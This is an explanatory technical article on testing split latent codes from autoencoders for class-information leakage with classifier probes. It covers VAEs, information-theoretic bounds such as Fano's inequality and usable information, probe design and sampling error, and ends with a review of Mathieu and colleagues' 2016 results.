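# Classifier probes as a test for leakage in split latent codes

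## Split latent codes and the classifier test

A split latent code represents an input, such as an image or a voice recording, as two vectors. One is meant to hold the class of the input (which digit, which person) and the other everything else about it (slant, pose, lighting). Neural networks learn these codes from data, and information about the class often ends up in the wrong vector. To test for this leakage, researchers train a small classifier to predict the class from each vector alone. The classifier should succeed on the class vector and do no better than guessing on the other. *TraceDiffusion* (2026), an image-generation method for sharing private data, requires near-chance results on similar checks before the next stage of training begins.

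### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

Most split codes come from autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder, which turns an input x into a short vector of numbers called the latent code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image, a sound or whatever the input was. Training adjusts both halves until Dec(Enc(x)) is close to x. A common test case is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. The encoder might reduce an image's 784 pixel values to 32 numbers, from which the decoder redraws the digit. Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, note that autoencoders encourage codes that keep as much information about the input as possible. This helps the decoder redraw the input, but it doesn't train the network to keep different kinds of information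 apart.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds randomness. For each input its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate of the code, which together describe a small Gaussian cloud, written q(z|x). The decoder receives a random draw z from that cloud. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

E[−log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation over draws from the cloud is the reconstruction error. The KL divergence measures how far the cloud lies from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard normal. If the cloud matched p(z) for every image, the code would contain no information about the image, so the KL term penalizes information in the code. It also lets the model generate new images by decoding a z drawn from p(z).

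### Two parts and their uses

*Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training* (Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes a VAE whose encoder has two outputs, Enc(x) = (s, z). The vector s is the class part and z is the residual part. Only z has a Gaussian distribution and a KL penalty. The two outputs share most of the encoder's layers and branch at the end. For MNIST, each part had 16 numbers. Ideally, s holds the digit's identity, and z holds its slant, its stroke width and the writer's other habits.

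The training labels give only the class. Nobody labels slant or stroke width, so the residual part is defined as whatever remains once the class is removed. The class also depends on the task. In *Open-Ended Content-Style Recombination Via Leakage Filtering*, Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) give the example of face photographs, where the class is identity if the task is to recognise people but expression if it is to recognise emotions.

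One use of the split is to recombine parts from different examples. Decoding the class part of a 3 with the residual part of a 7 should give a 3 in the handwriting of the 7. The same operation on speech would put one person's words into another person's voice. The recombined examples can also be used as extra training data. Ridgeway and Mozer trained a classifier on 1,299 kinds of handwritten character with five examples of each, and adding recombined examples raised its accuracy from 26.1% to 52.4%.

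A second use of split codes is to remove a nuisance. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, warn that a network trained to detect disease may rely on hospital-specific markers or on demographic attributes that happen to correlate with the disease in the training data. In one of their cases, the target is fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and the nuisance is the patient's sex. Privacy requires stricter separation. *DP-VOXLET* (2026), a speaker anonymization method, assumes an encoder that separates a speaker's attributes from what the speaker says. If these attributes leak into the vector for the words, an adversary may be able to identify the speaker, and the privacy guarantee no longer fully holds.

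The split can also help with classes that were absent from training. A decoder that takes a class label as input has no label for a new person. Mathieu and colleagues made s a vector of real numbers so that the encoder could place new identities in the same space as the training identities. MNIST cannot be used to test this, because all ten digits appear in its training set.

### Names for the parts

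Papers use different names for the two parts, and "content" is the word most likely to mislead. Ridgeway and Mozer follow a tradition from around 2000 in which content is the class and style is the rest. In *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement*, Gabbay and Hoshen (2019) note the field's inconsistent notation and use "content" for the residual part. *VQ-Style* (2026), on human movement, labels each clip by its style and treats the unlabelled remainder as content, the reverse of Ridgeway and Mozer's usage. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation with Cycle-Consistent Variational Auto-Encoders*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2018) keep the terms of Mathieu and colleagues. "Residual" has a precedent in *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* (2021).

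| Work | Class part | Residual part |
|---|---|---|
| Mathieu and colleagues; Jha and colleagues | specified | unspecified |
| Szabó and colleagues | common | varying |
| Ridgeway and Mozer | content | style |
| Gabbay and Hoshen | class | content |
| *VQ-Style* | style | content |
| *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* | attributes of interest | residual |

### The degenerate solution

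The reconstruction error does not reward a proper split. If the encoder fully describes a digit in the residual part z, for example as a thin 7 leaning right, the decoder can redraw it from z alone, whatever s contains. Mathieu and colleagues call this outcome the degenerate solution, and Szabó and colleagues call it the shortcut problem.

Good reconstructions cannot reveal whether class information has leaked into the residual part of the code, z. The decoder reconstructs an image from that image's own z and class part, s. In the degenerate case, z already describes the image completely, so the error is as low as it would be with a proper split. Mathieu and colleagues and Jha and colleagues use a slightly harder task, in which the decoder rebuilds an image from its own z and the s of a different image of the same class. This task cannot reveal the leakage either, because a decoder that does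 not use s incurs no penalty.

Sharper reconstructions can even be a sign of worse separation. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (*Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, 2016) studied a related kind of separation and found that codes that mixed all the factors together often gave the sharpest images. Well-separated codes often gave blurry ones, because the pressure that separates the factors also limits how much information the code can hold. Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (*Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, 2026) describe a model that redraws digits almost perfectly even though the digit can be identified from the residual part of its code.

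The KL term of a VAE penalizes information in z but not in s, which discourages leakage into z but doesn't reliably prevent it. On photographs of toys, Gabbay and Hoshen found that 126 of the 128 coordinates of a residual part had collapsed to the standard normal and carried no information. The other two had large means and very small variances, so information could still pass through them. Another remedy is to make the residual part smaller. Szabó and colleagues tried residual parts of 2, 16 and 128 numbers on computer-rendered cars, and without further measures, the transfer of car type from one image to another got worse as the residual part grew. They regard the search for the right size as slow trial and error and prefer adversarial training. In their version, the network is trained to fool a second network, which is trained to tell recombined images from real ones.

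The degenerate solution does show up in a swap test, which decodes the class part of one input with the residual part of another. Given the class part of a 3 and the residual part of a 7, a degenerate decoder returns the original 7. But the swap test can miss leakage, meaning class information in the residual part. Grundhuber and Habets (2026) point out in *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction* that a decoder may learn to ignore redundant information in the wrong vector. The swapped output then looks correct even though the leakage is still there. This may be harmless if the goal is only to generate new images, but it is serious if the goal is to hide a speaker's identity, because an eavesdropper who has the code does not need the decoder to extract that identity.

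### The test, step by step

The classifier test examines the code directly, without the decoder. Mathieu and colleagues adopted it partly because they knew of no standard benchmark for separation, and because the usual likelihood scores for generative models are a poor measure of image quality.

1. Freeze the encoder, so that the test measures the code and cannot change it.
2. Encode a set of labelled images. Each image gives a class part, a residual part and a known digit.
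3. Train one classifier to predict the digit from the class parts, and a separate classifier to predict it from the residual parts.
4. Score both classifiers on images that neither of them saw in training.
5. Compare both accuracies with the chance level.

A classifier trained on a frozen code in this way is a probe. A fresh probe is one trained from scratch after the encoder is frozen. Fresh probes are needed because some encoders are trained against a classifier that tries to predict the class from the residual part. That classifier may fail where a fresh probe succeeds. Jha and colleagues and Mathieu and colleagues both used small two-layer networks as probes. How powerful a probe should be depends on how its accuracy relates to the information in the code.

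Step 3 calls for two classifiers because the two parts of the code are different spaces. Often they differ even in size. Outside MNIST, Mathieu and colleagues used 64 numbers for the class part and 512 for the residual part, so a classifier built for one cannot take the other as input. Even if the sizes were equal, the third number of the class part would have no relation to the third number of the residual part. A classifier trained on class parts would probably fail on residual parts even if they encoded the digit in some other form, so its failure would not show whether there was leakage.

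"Unseen" in step 4 needs a careful definition, because a probe has one output for each label and cannot identify a person missing from its own training data. Grundhuber and Habets, who tested a network that compresses speech, therefore took 100 known speakers and split each speaker's recordings, using 80% to train the probe and 10% each for validation and testing. When the test classes are entirely new, the probe has to predict a broader label that old and new classes share. For example, Mathieu and colleagues had the probe predict a toy's category instead of the individual toy.

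The chance level is the accuracy that a classifier can reach without using the code. It depends on how many classes there are and how common each one is in the test data. For ten equally common digits, it is 10%. If three in every ten test images were ones, a classifier that always answered "one" would score 30%, so a score of 30% from the residual part would not be a sign of leakage. In *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis* (2026), the baseline for predicting a speaker's gender is 52.9% because the recordings are not evenly divided by gender. Some researchers avoid this problem by reporting the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for blind guessing whatever the class frequencies. *TraceDiffusion* uses this measure and requires a value of about 0.5 for every labelled attribute.

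### Reading the two scores

Each part can score high or at chance, which gives four outcomes.

| Class part | Residual part | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| high | chance | the intended split |
| high | high | leakage: both parts reveal the class |
| chance | high | the class sits in the residual part |
| chance | chance | neither part alone reveals the class to this probe |

If both scores are high, the probes don't show which part the decoder uses. The solution may be degenerate, with an informative class part that the decoder doesn't use, or the decoder may rely on the class part and not use the class information that leaked into the residual part. A swap test can distinguish these cases. If the class part scores at chance, the residual part scores high, and the model still redraws the right digits, the decoder almost certainly takes their identity from z.

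If both probes score at chance, the result is harder to interpret. The encoder may have dropped the class, in which case the reconstructions should show the wrong digits. The probes may also have failed to learn, which a probe trained on the raw images would help to check. In principle, the two parts could also reveal the class together even though neither does alone. For example, suppose z holds a random digit r, and s holds the last digit of the true digit plus r. Neither number alone helps to guess the true digit, but subtracting r from s modulo 10 recovers it. A trained network is unlikely to learn exactly this scheme, but a probe trained on both parts together would detect it.

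Real scores tend to fall between the extremes. In one speech network that Grundhuber and Habets examined, a probe named the speaker correctly 83.1% of the time from the vector intended for speech and 26.3% of the time from the vector intended for room acoustics. They use the gap of 56.8 points as their measure and conclude that speaker identity is effectively confined to the speech vector. But 26.3% is far above chance, which is 1% for 100 equally common voices. The gap is a reasonable way to rank networks, but the 26.3% is more relevant when the acoustics vector must not reveal the speaker's identity.

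An untrained encoder is a useful second baseline. Gabbay and Hoshen ran the test after every round of training and found that a residual encoder with random weights already carried information about the class, which training then had to remove. A leak may therefore be left over from before training. A class part that scores somewhat above chance is also weak evidence of learning, because an untrained encoder can carry class information too.

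The test also works in the other direction if labels exist for something that belongs in the residual part. Müller and Berens used digits labeled by range (0–4 or 5–9) and by stroke thickness (thin or thick). Predicting each label from each vector gives four accuracies. Each vector should score high on its own label and about 50%, which is chance, on the other.

All of these scores evaluate each part of the code as a whole. Other measures evaluate single coordinates. The mutual information gap, for example, measures how much more information the most informative coordinate carries about a factor than the second most informative one. A class part that spreads a digit's identity evenly over all 16 of its coordinates would score badly on that measure even if the residual part contained no information about the digit.

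## What a probe's accuracy says about information

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the code, so it does not directly measure how much class information the code contains. Information theory can convert accuracy on unseen data into a minimum amount of class information in the code, whatever the type of probe. A maximum is much harder to establish, because a better probe might extract more.

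### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a label Y measures, in bits, how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the code:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log2 p(y)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A label with K equally common classes has an entropy of log2 K bits, which is 3.32 bits for ten digits. Unequal class frequencies lower the entropy because they make the label easier to guess.

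The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once the code Z is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

The mutual information between a code and a label is zero if the two are statistically independent, and it equals the label's entropy, H(Y), if the code determines the label. A residual part that revealed only whether a digit is odd or even would contain 1 bit about the digit, because it would narrow ten equally likely possibilities to five.

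Strictly defined, leakage is the mutual information between the residual part and the class. Calculating it requires the full probability distribution of the code, which nobody knows for vectors of 16 or 512 numbers, so probes offer an indirect way to measure it.

### From accuracy to bits

Fano's inequality, which dates from the early 1950s, relates a classifier's error rate to conditional entropy. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) surveys its usual role, which is to prove that a task is impossible because every method must make errors when there is too little information. A leakage test uses the inequality in the other direction, to show that if a probe makes few errors, the information must be in the code it reads.

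To derive it, imagine a receiver who has the residual part of an image and a trained probe. A sender knows the true digit and wants to pass it on in as few bits as possible. The sender first reports whether the probe's guess is right. If the probe's error rate is e, this costs on average

h(e) = −e log2 e − (1−e) log2(1−e)

bits, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If the guess is right, nothing more is needed. If it is wrong, the sender must pick out one of the other K−1 digits, which costs at most log2(K−1) bits. The receiver's remaining uncertainty therefore cannot exceed h(e) + e log2(K−1). Subtracting this from log2 K gives a lower bound for K equally common classes:

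I(Z;Y) ≥ log2 K − h(e) − e log2(K−1)

The table applies the bound to three accuracies that Jha and colleagues report for the residual parts of different MNIST models. All values except the accuracies and error rates are in bits.

| Accuracy | Error rate e | h(e) | e log2 9 | Minimum information, of a possible 3.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.56% | 0.8244 | 0.67 | 2.61 | 0.04 |
| 66.83% | 0.3317 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
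| 96.08% | 0.0392 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 2.96 |

The bound is exactly zero at 10% accuracy, which is chance, and rises slowly just above that. An accuracy of 17.56% is about a twelfth of the way from 10% to 100%, but it guarantees only about a hundredth of the possible information.

A code can contain much more information about the digit than the minimum calculated from a probe's accuracy. If the code reveals only whether the digit is odd or even, the best possible probe guesses one of five digits and scores 20%. From that accuracy, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 0.06 bits, although the code contains a full bit. The bound is exact only if the probe is equally reliable on every image and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits.

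Accuracy also gives an upper bound if no classifier can beat it. At such an accuracy a, the code contains at most log2(Ka) bits about the label. For ten digits, this is 1 bit at 20% and 0.81 bits at 17.56%. In practice, nobody can check that a trained probe is the best possible one, so only the lower bound is safe to use.

### The bound from the probe's loss

Accuracy counts only the probe's top guess. Most probes output a probability q(y|z) for every class, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log2 q(y|z) over the true labels. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, write this loss as the conditional entropy plus a penalty for wrong probabilities:

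loss = H(Y|Z) + average KL(p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z))

Here p(y|z) is the true probability of each class given the code. A KL divergence is never negative, so the loss is at least H(Y|Z), and

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − loss

For the odd-or-even code, a well-trained probe assigns a probability of one fifth to each of the five remaining digits. Its loss is log2 5, or 2.32 bits, so the bound gives the full bit of information, which the accuracy barely showed. Most software reports this loss in natural logarithms, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits.

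Fano's bound is a special case of the loss bound. If a probe with accuracy a always assigns probability a to its top guess and divides the rest equally among the other classes, its loss is exactly h(e) + e log2(K−1), where e = 1 − a. A probe whose confidence rises on easy images and falls on hard ones can have a lower loss, while an overconfident probe has a higher one. For example, a probe with 66.83% accuracy that assigned 99% probability to every top guess would give a loss bound of only 0.06 bits, compared with 1.35 bits from Fano's inequality. Both are valid lower bounds, so the larger one is more informative.

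Both also require data that the probe has not seen. A probe that has memorised its training examples can reach a loss near zero on them even if the code is pure noise.

An encoder with a lower probe score does not necessarily leak less, because the scores give only lower bounds on information, and the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound on the difference. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. The word can in principle be recovered from its BERT vector, so that vector must contain at least as much information about the word's part of speech as the fastText vector does. But in several of the eleven languages they tested, the estimate for BERT was lower, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute these impossible results to the difficulty of learning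 from a finite training set.

### Why a score at chance proves little

If the residual part were independent of the class, no probe could predict unseen labels from it better than chance. Accuracy reliably above chance therefore proves leakage, provided the training data contains no test items. If accuracy is at chance, the residual part may still contain class information that this probe, trained in this way, did not detect.

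A small example shows how a probe can fail completely. Suppose there are two equally common classes, A and B, and the residual part consists of two numbers, u and v. The encoder sets u to +1 or −1 at random, then sets v to u for class A and to −u for class B.

| u | v | Class |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | A |
| −1 | −1 | A |
| +1 | −1 | B |
| −1 | +1 | B |

In a parity code, also called XOR, each number alone is a fair coin flip in both classes, but together the numbers determine the class, so the code contains the full 1 bit of information about it.

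A linear probe computes a weighted sum of u and v and converts it into a probability. Neither number is correlated with the class, so any weight other than zero increases the average loss. Training drives the weights to zero, and the probe gives both classes a probability of one half for every input. Its loss is 1 bit, so the bound is zero. Minimising the cross-entropy does not lead to the straight lines that put three of the four points on the correct side. A network with two hidden units can solve the problem. One unit computes max(0, u+v) and the other computes max(0, −u−v). Their sum is 2 for class A and 0 for class B.

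Trained encoders are rarely this extreme, but the type of probe can still change the result greatly. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li, 2026) describes an image generator whose encoder represents each image with 64 numbers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a linear probe scored 50.26% and a network with 200 hidden units scored 66.58% on the same codes. By Fano's inequality, the linear result implies at least 0.75 bits of class information and the nonlinear one at least 1.34 bits. These codes are not split, so class information in them is desirable and the figures are not evidence of leakage, but a 16-point gap would matter just as much in the residual part of a split code.

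The choice of probe can reverse a ranking. In the same comparison, an older method called DIM scored slightly below the new model with the linear probe, at 49.62%, but clearly above it with the nonlinear probe, at 69.13%. Sumba and colleagues also compared their codes with those of an existing image encoder on the much larger ImageNet dataset. The gap between the two was about one point with linear probes (9.07% and 8.00%) and about 16 points with nonlinear probes (27.96% and 12.34%).

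### Usable information

Mutual information includes everything that unlimited computation could extract, so it can be too strict a standard. Pimentel and colleagues point out that BERT almost certainly never gives two different sentences the same vectors, so its vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. The same reasoning applies to a deterministic image encoder. If no two images share a residual part, a large enough lookup table could map each residual part to the correct digit, however well the encoder had scrambled that information.

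Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that takes the observer's abilities into account. Their example is an encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but an interceptor who cannot decrypt it learns almost nothing. To define usable information, choose a family V of allowed probes, such as all linear ones. Let H_V(Y|Z) be the lowest average loss that any probe in V can reach with the code, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can reach without the code. Then

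I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For the parity code, usable information is 0 bits if V contains only linear probes and 1 bit if V includes small networks. Unlike mutual information, it can increase when someone processes the code, for example by decrypting it.

In a leakage test, a score at chance suggests that the code contains little information that the tested family of probes can use. That family should match what a realistic user or attacker could train. Linear probes are rarely a good match, since small networks are easy to train.

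Xu and colleagues also tested what happens when the family of probes changes. They used adversarial training on three datasets to remove a sensitive attribute, such as age or gender, from a code. The type of adversary used in training could usually recover little about the attribute, but other types could recover more. In one case, they trained the code against a method that predicts the attribute from nearby training examples. A two-layer network then recovered the attribute with an area under the ROC curve of 0.857, where 0.5 is chance. A leakage test should therefore use several kinds of fresh probes, not just retrained copies of the original adversary.

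Some class information in the residual part may also be legitimate. If people tend to slant their sevens more than their zeros, a residual part that correctly records slant will contain some information about the digit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version of the measure, which counts only the information the code adds beyond what a second variable already provides. With slant as the second variable, this version would separate the digit information that comes with slant from any further leakage.

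### Probes that credit the code with structure

Much of the debate about how strong a probe should be comes from language research, where the aim is often to show that a model has learned grammar. A powerful probe is a problem there, because it might learn the grammar itself. Higgins and colleagues chose a weak linear classifier for a similar reason in their work on images. The classifier could not separate mixed factors, so a good score meant the code had already separated them.

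Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was given a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

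| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe suits their purpose better because it is almost as accurate and much less able to memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining neural networks, still presents selectivity as a safeguard against reading too much into high accuracy.

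Selectivity is the wrong criterion for choosing a leakage probe. A probe can memorise labels word by word only if it can recognise the words from their vectors, and word identity is also information in the code. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions testing probes on random labels on similar grounds. Its probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that success on random labels does not necessarily come entirely from the probe.

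Pimentel and colleagues go further and reject the distinction between a code that contains the answer and a probe that learns the task. For estimating mutual information, the best probe is the one with the lowest loss on unseen data, because it gives the tightest bound. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction, but find that control tasks and Pimentel and colleagues' alternative baseline lead to very similar choices of probe. The dispute still matters for language research, which may be studying how easily a model's knowledge can be extracted. For leakage, the argument for the strongest probe is convincing, because the test is meant to find the information however the encoder stored it.

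Control labels still have two uses in a leakage test. One is to shuffle all the class labels and repeat the whole procedure. The score should then be at chance, and a higher one points to a fault such as duplicate images in the training and test sets. The other is to rule out the possibility that a probe scores well only by detecting something correlated with the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transferring an internal state of a language model will succeed. States from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat it. An equivalent test for digits would shuffle the labels only among images with the same slant.

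### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. In their online code, a sender and a receiver again both have the latent codes, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without using a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to compress the next one. They retrain on all the labels sent so far before each new block, until every label has been sent. The description length is the total number of bits sent, and it is short if the probe learns quickly from a few examples.

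Description length can reveal differences that accuracy hides. On the lowest layer of ELMo, a probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random ones. The random labels had a description length of 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real labels, even though the higher accuracy makes them look easier.

Description length is a useful second figure in a leakage test. It indicates how many labelled examples an attacker would need, which matters for privacy. It also gives a valid lower bound on information, since the probe predicts only labels it has not yet seen. But the bound tends to be low, because the total includes the extra bits needed while the probe is still learning. A leak that takes a great many examples to extract may therefore not shorten the description at all.

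### Training choices that change the score

A larger probe is not always stronger, because a probe family that is too flexible may fit accidents of the training set and do worse on unseen data. A family that is too simple, though, misses the relationship between code and class. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information depends on the family's flexibility and the number of examples N, and that it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

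For this reason, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks for each estimate, with randomly chosen depths, widths and other settings. They selected the one with the lowest validation loss and used the test set only for the final figure. The same procedure suits a leakage test, where choosing the network on the test set would inflate the score.

Too little training data usually lowers a probe's score, especially for information that is hard to extract. Hewitt and Liang cut their training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then to 400. Parts of speech remained fairly easy to predict, but accuracy fell significantly on the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. A simple check is to train the probe on a quarter, half and all of the available data. If accuracy is still rising at the end, more data would probably reveal more leakage.

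Stopping training when the validation loss starts to rise prevents overfitting and usually raises a probe's score, but stopping after a small, fixed number of steps can lower the score and hide a leak. A leak in the parity code is likely to be missed this way, because neither number is useful alone and a network may make almost no progress at first. Hewitt and Liang found that early stopping had little effect on part-of-speech probes, but that task is easy enough for a linear probe to solve.

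A probe's random starting weights also affect its accuracy. Voita and Titov compared two layers of ELMo and got accuracies of 97.48% and 97.31% with one random seed, then 97.38% and 97.48% with another, which reversed the layers' order. Differences of a few tenths of a point between encoders mean little without repeated runs.

### Sampling error

The bounds apply to a probe's true accuracy, which a finite test set can only estimate. If the true accuracy is p and the n test items are independent, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1−p)/n). About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. For a probe that guesses blindly among ten equally common classes:

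| Test items | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 9.4% to 10.6% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 5.8% to 14.2% |

An accuracy of 13% would be clear evidence of leakage with 10,000 test items, but with 200 it could easily be luck. A small test set also makes chance-level accuracy weaker evidence against leakage. If a probe gets 20 of 200 items right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 15%.

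A large test set has the opposite problem, because it can detect leaks too small to matter. An accuracy of 11% on 10,000 items is more than three standard errors above chance, but the minimum information it implies is less than a thousandth of a bit. The cross-entropy bound can help show whether the code leaks more than that minimum, as it did with the odd-or-even code.

The formula also assumes that the test items are independent. Two hundred recordings of ten speakers are not independent, because a probe that recognises one recording of a speaker will probably recognise the others. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than 2.1 points. One way to estimate it is to resample whole speakers instead of single recordings and measure how much the accuracy varies.

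## Mathieu and colleagues, 2016: characters, toys and faces

Mathieu and colleagues ran the classifier test on three image collections: video-game characters, toys and faces. Their probe got most labels right from the class part but did barely better than chance with the residual part. Jha and colleagues, among others, later copied the procedure, so its design affects much of the later evidence on leakage.

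### Precedents in fair representation learning

The test was not new. Research on fair representations tries to remove a sensitive attribute, such as age or gender, from a code so that decisions based on the code cannot depend on that attribute. The attribute corresponds to the class and the code to the residual part. Mathieu and colleagues cite two works from this field as closely related to their own.

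Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, trained two fresh probes to predict the attribute from the finished code. One was logistic regression, which is linear, and the other was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On census data, the random forest could still predict the attribute from an older method's codes, even though that method gave the least discriminatory decisions of those compared.

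Louizos and colleagues also tried to remove the direction of the light from photographs of faces. There were five directions, so chance accuracy would be 20% if all were equally common. Logistic regression predicted the direction with 96.1% accuracy from the original images and 56.5% from the codes. The random forest, supposedly the more powerful probe, reached only 43.5% from the codes. Both probes detected a good deal of leakage, and the simpler one detected more. Logistic regression was also more accurate in all twelve of their tests on product reviews, where the probes predicted the type of product reviewed.

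In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) trained a classifier to predict the attribute from the code while training the encoder to make it fail. They reported the accuracy of the decisions and the difference between two groups in the share of favourable decisions, but did not train a fresh probe afterwards. They proved that the difference in favourable decisions is small if no classifier of the allowed type can distinguish the groups by their codes. The converse does not hold, so their fairness scores cannot rule out leakage.

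By 2014, researchers had also compared the two parts of a split code in this way on photographs of faces. Mathieu and colleagues contributed a new model and a set of scores for both parts of its code. The class part could represent identities that were absent from training.

### The model

The model is the two-headed VAE introduced earlier, with a deterministic class part, s, and a random residual part, z. Only z has a Gaussian prior and a KL penalty. Each training step uses three images. Two of them, x1 and x1′, show the same class, for example one game character in two poses. The third, x2, normally shows another class.

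1. The encoder produces the codes of all three images.
2. The decoder rebuilds x1 from z1 and s1, then again from z1 and s1′. Training reduces both errors.
3. The decoder combines z1 with s2. The result should show the character from x2 in the pose from x1.
4. A second network, the discriminator, receives this image together with the label of x2. It estimates the probability that the image is a real picture of that class.

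Step 3 has no correct answer to compare with, because the training data may contain no picture of the second character in that exact pose. Earlier methods needed such matched pictures. The discriminator replaces them with a weaker requirement, that the image should pass for a real member of the right class. The adversarial term is

L_gan = log Disc(x2, id2) + log(1 − Disc(Dec(z1, s2), id2))

where id2 is the label of x2. The discriminator learns to make this term large, by accepting real images and rejecting swapped ones. The encoder and decoder learn to make it small. Their full loss is the reconstruction error plus the KL term plus λ times L_gan, where λ sets the weight of the adversarial part.

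This blocks the degenerate solution described earlier. If the decoder ignored s2, it would redraw the first character, and the discriminator, which has the second character's label, could easily reject the result. To pass the discriminator, the decoder has to take the identity from s.

However, the discriminator receives only images, not z, so it cannot detect class information in z that the decoder ignores. Only the KL penalty and the random noise in z discourage this kind of leakage. Edwards and Storkey's adversary, by contrast, takes the code itself as input. One advantage of Mathieu and colleagues' design is that the encoder never trains against a classifier of z, so it cannot have adapted to defeat one.

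### Why they chose classification

Most of the evaluation was visual. Mathieu and colleagues inspected swapped images, gradual transitions between two codes, and images generated from a real class part and a random residual part. They also searched for the images whose codes were closest to a given image's code. Neighbours in the class part should show the same character in different poses, and neighbours in the residual part should show different characters in the same pose.

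Mathieu and colleagues also wanted a numerical evaluation. They chose classification because there was no standard benchmark and the usual measure for generative models, likelihood, did not fit their model. Likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to unseen images. An ordinary VAE's training loss gives a bound on it, but the loss no longer does so once it includes the adversarial term. Likelihood is also a poor measure of separation, since a degenerate model can assign high probability to real images.

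### The probe and its targets

The probe was a two-layer neural network with 256 hidden units. Mathieu and colleagues stopped its training early based on validation performance. The label it was trained to predict differed between datasets and was not always the one used to split the latent code.

| Dataset | Classes used to train the model | Label the probe predicts | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
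| Sprites (game characters) | individual characters | structured labels | new characters |
| NORB (photographs of toys) | 25 individual toys | five toy categories | 25 new toys |
| Extended Yale B (photographs of faces) | 28 people | the same 28 people | new images of the same people |

Sprites has 672 characters, which differ in attributes such as body type, gender, hair and armor. "Structured labels" presumably means these attributes, but the paper does not explain how it combines them into a single error rate. The NORB categories are four-legged animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars. The test identities in both datasets are new, so the probe predicts labels that they share with the training identities. Extended Yale B has too few people to set some aside for testing, so each person appears in both the training set (roughly 600 images per person) and the test set (roughly 180),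 with different head positions and lighting.

### The results

The paper reports error rates instead of accuracies, so a low number means that the probe found the class.

| Dataset | Images | Error from residual part | Error from class part | Chance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprites | training | 58.6% | 5.5% | 60.7% |
| Sprites | test | 59.8% | 5.2% | 60.7% |
| NORB | training | 79.8% | 2.6% | 80.0% |
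| NORB | test | 79.9% | 13.5% | 80.0% |
| Extended Yale B | training | 96.4% | 0.05% | 96.4% |
| Extended Yale B | test | 96.4% | 0.08% | 96.4% |

The results for the class part are convincing. An error rate of 0.08% on the faces is about four mistakes in roughly 5,000 test images. By Fano's inequality, the class part must contain at least 4.79 of the 4.81 bits needed to identify one of 28 people who appear equally often. Even for the new toys, where the error rate is 13.5%, it must contain at least 1.48 of the 2.32 bits needed to name the category. Mathieu and colleagues add that these scores almost match those of a classifier trained directly on the task, but their table does not include such a classifier.

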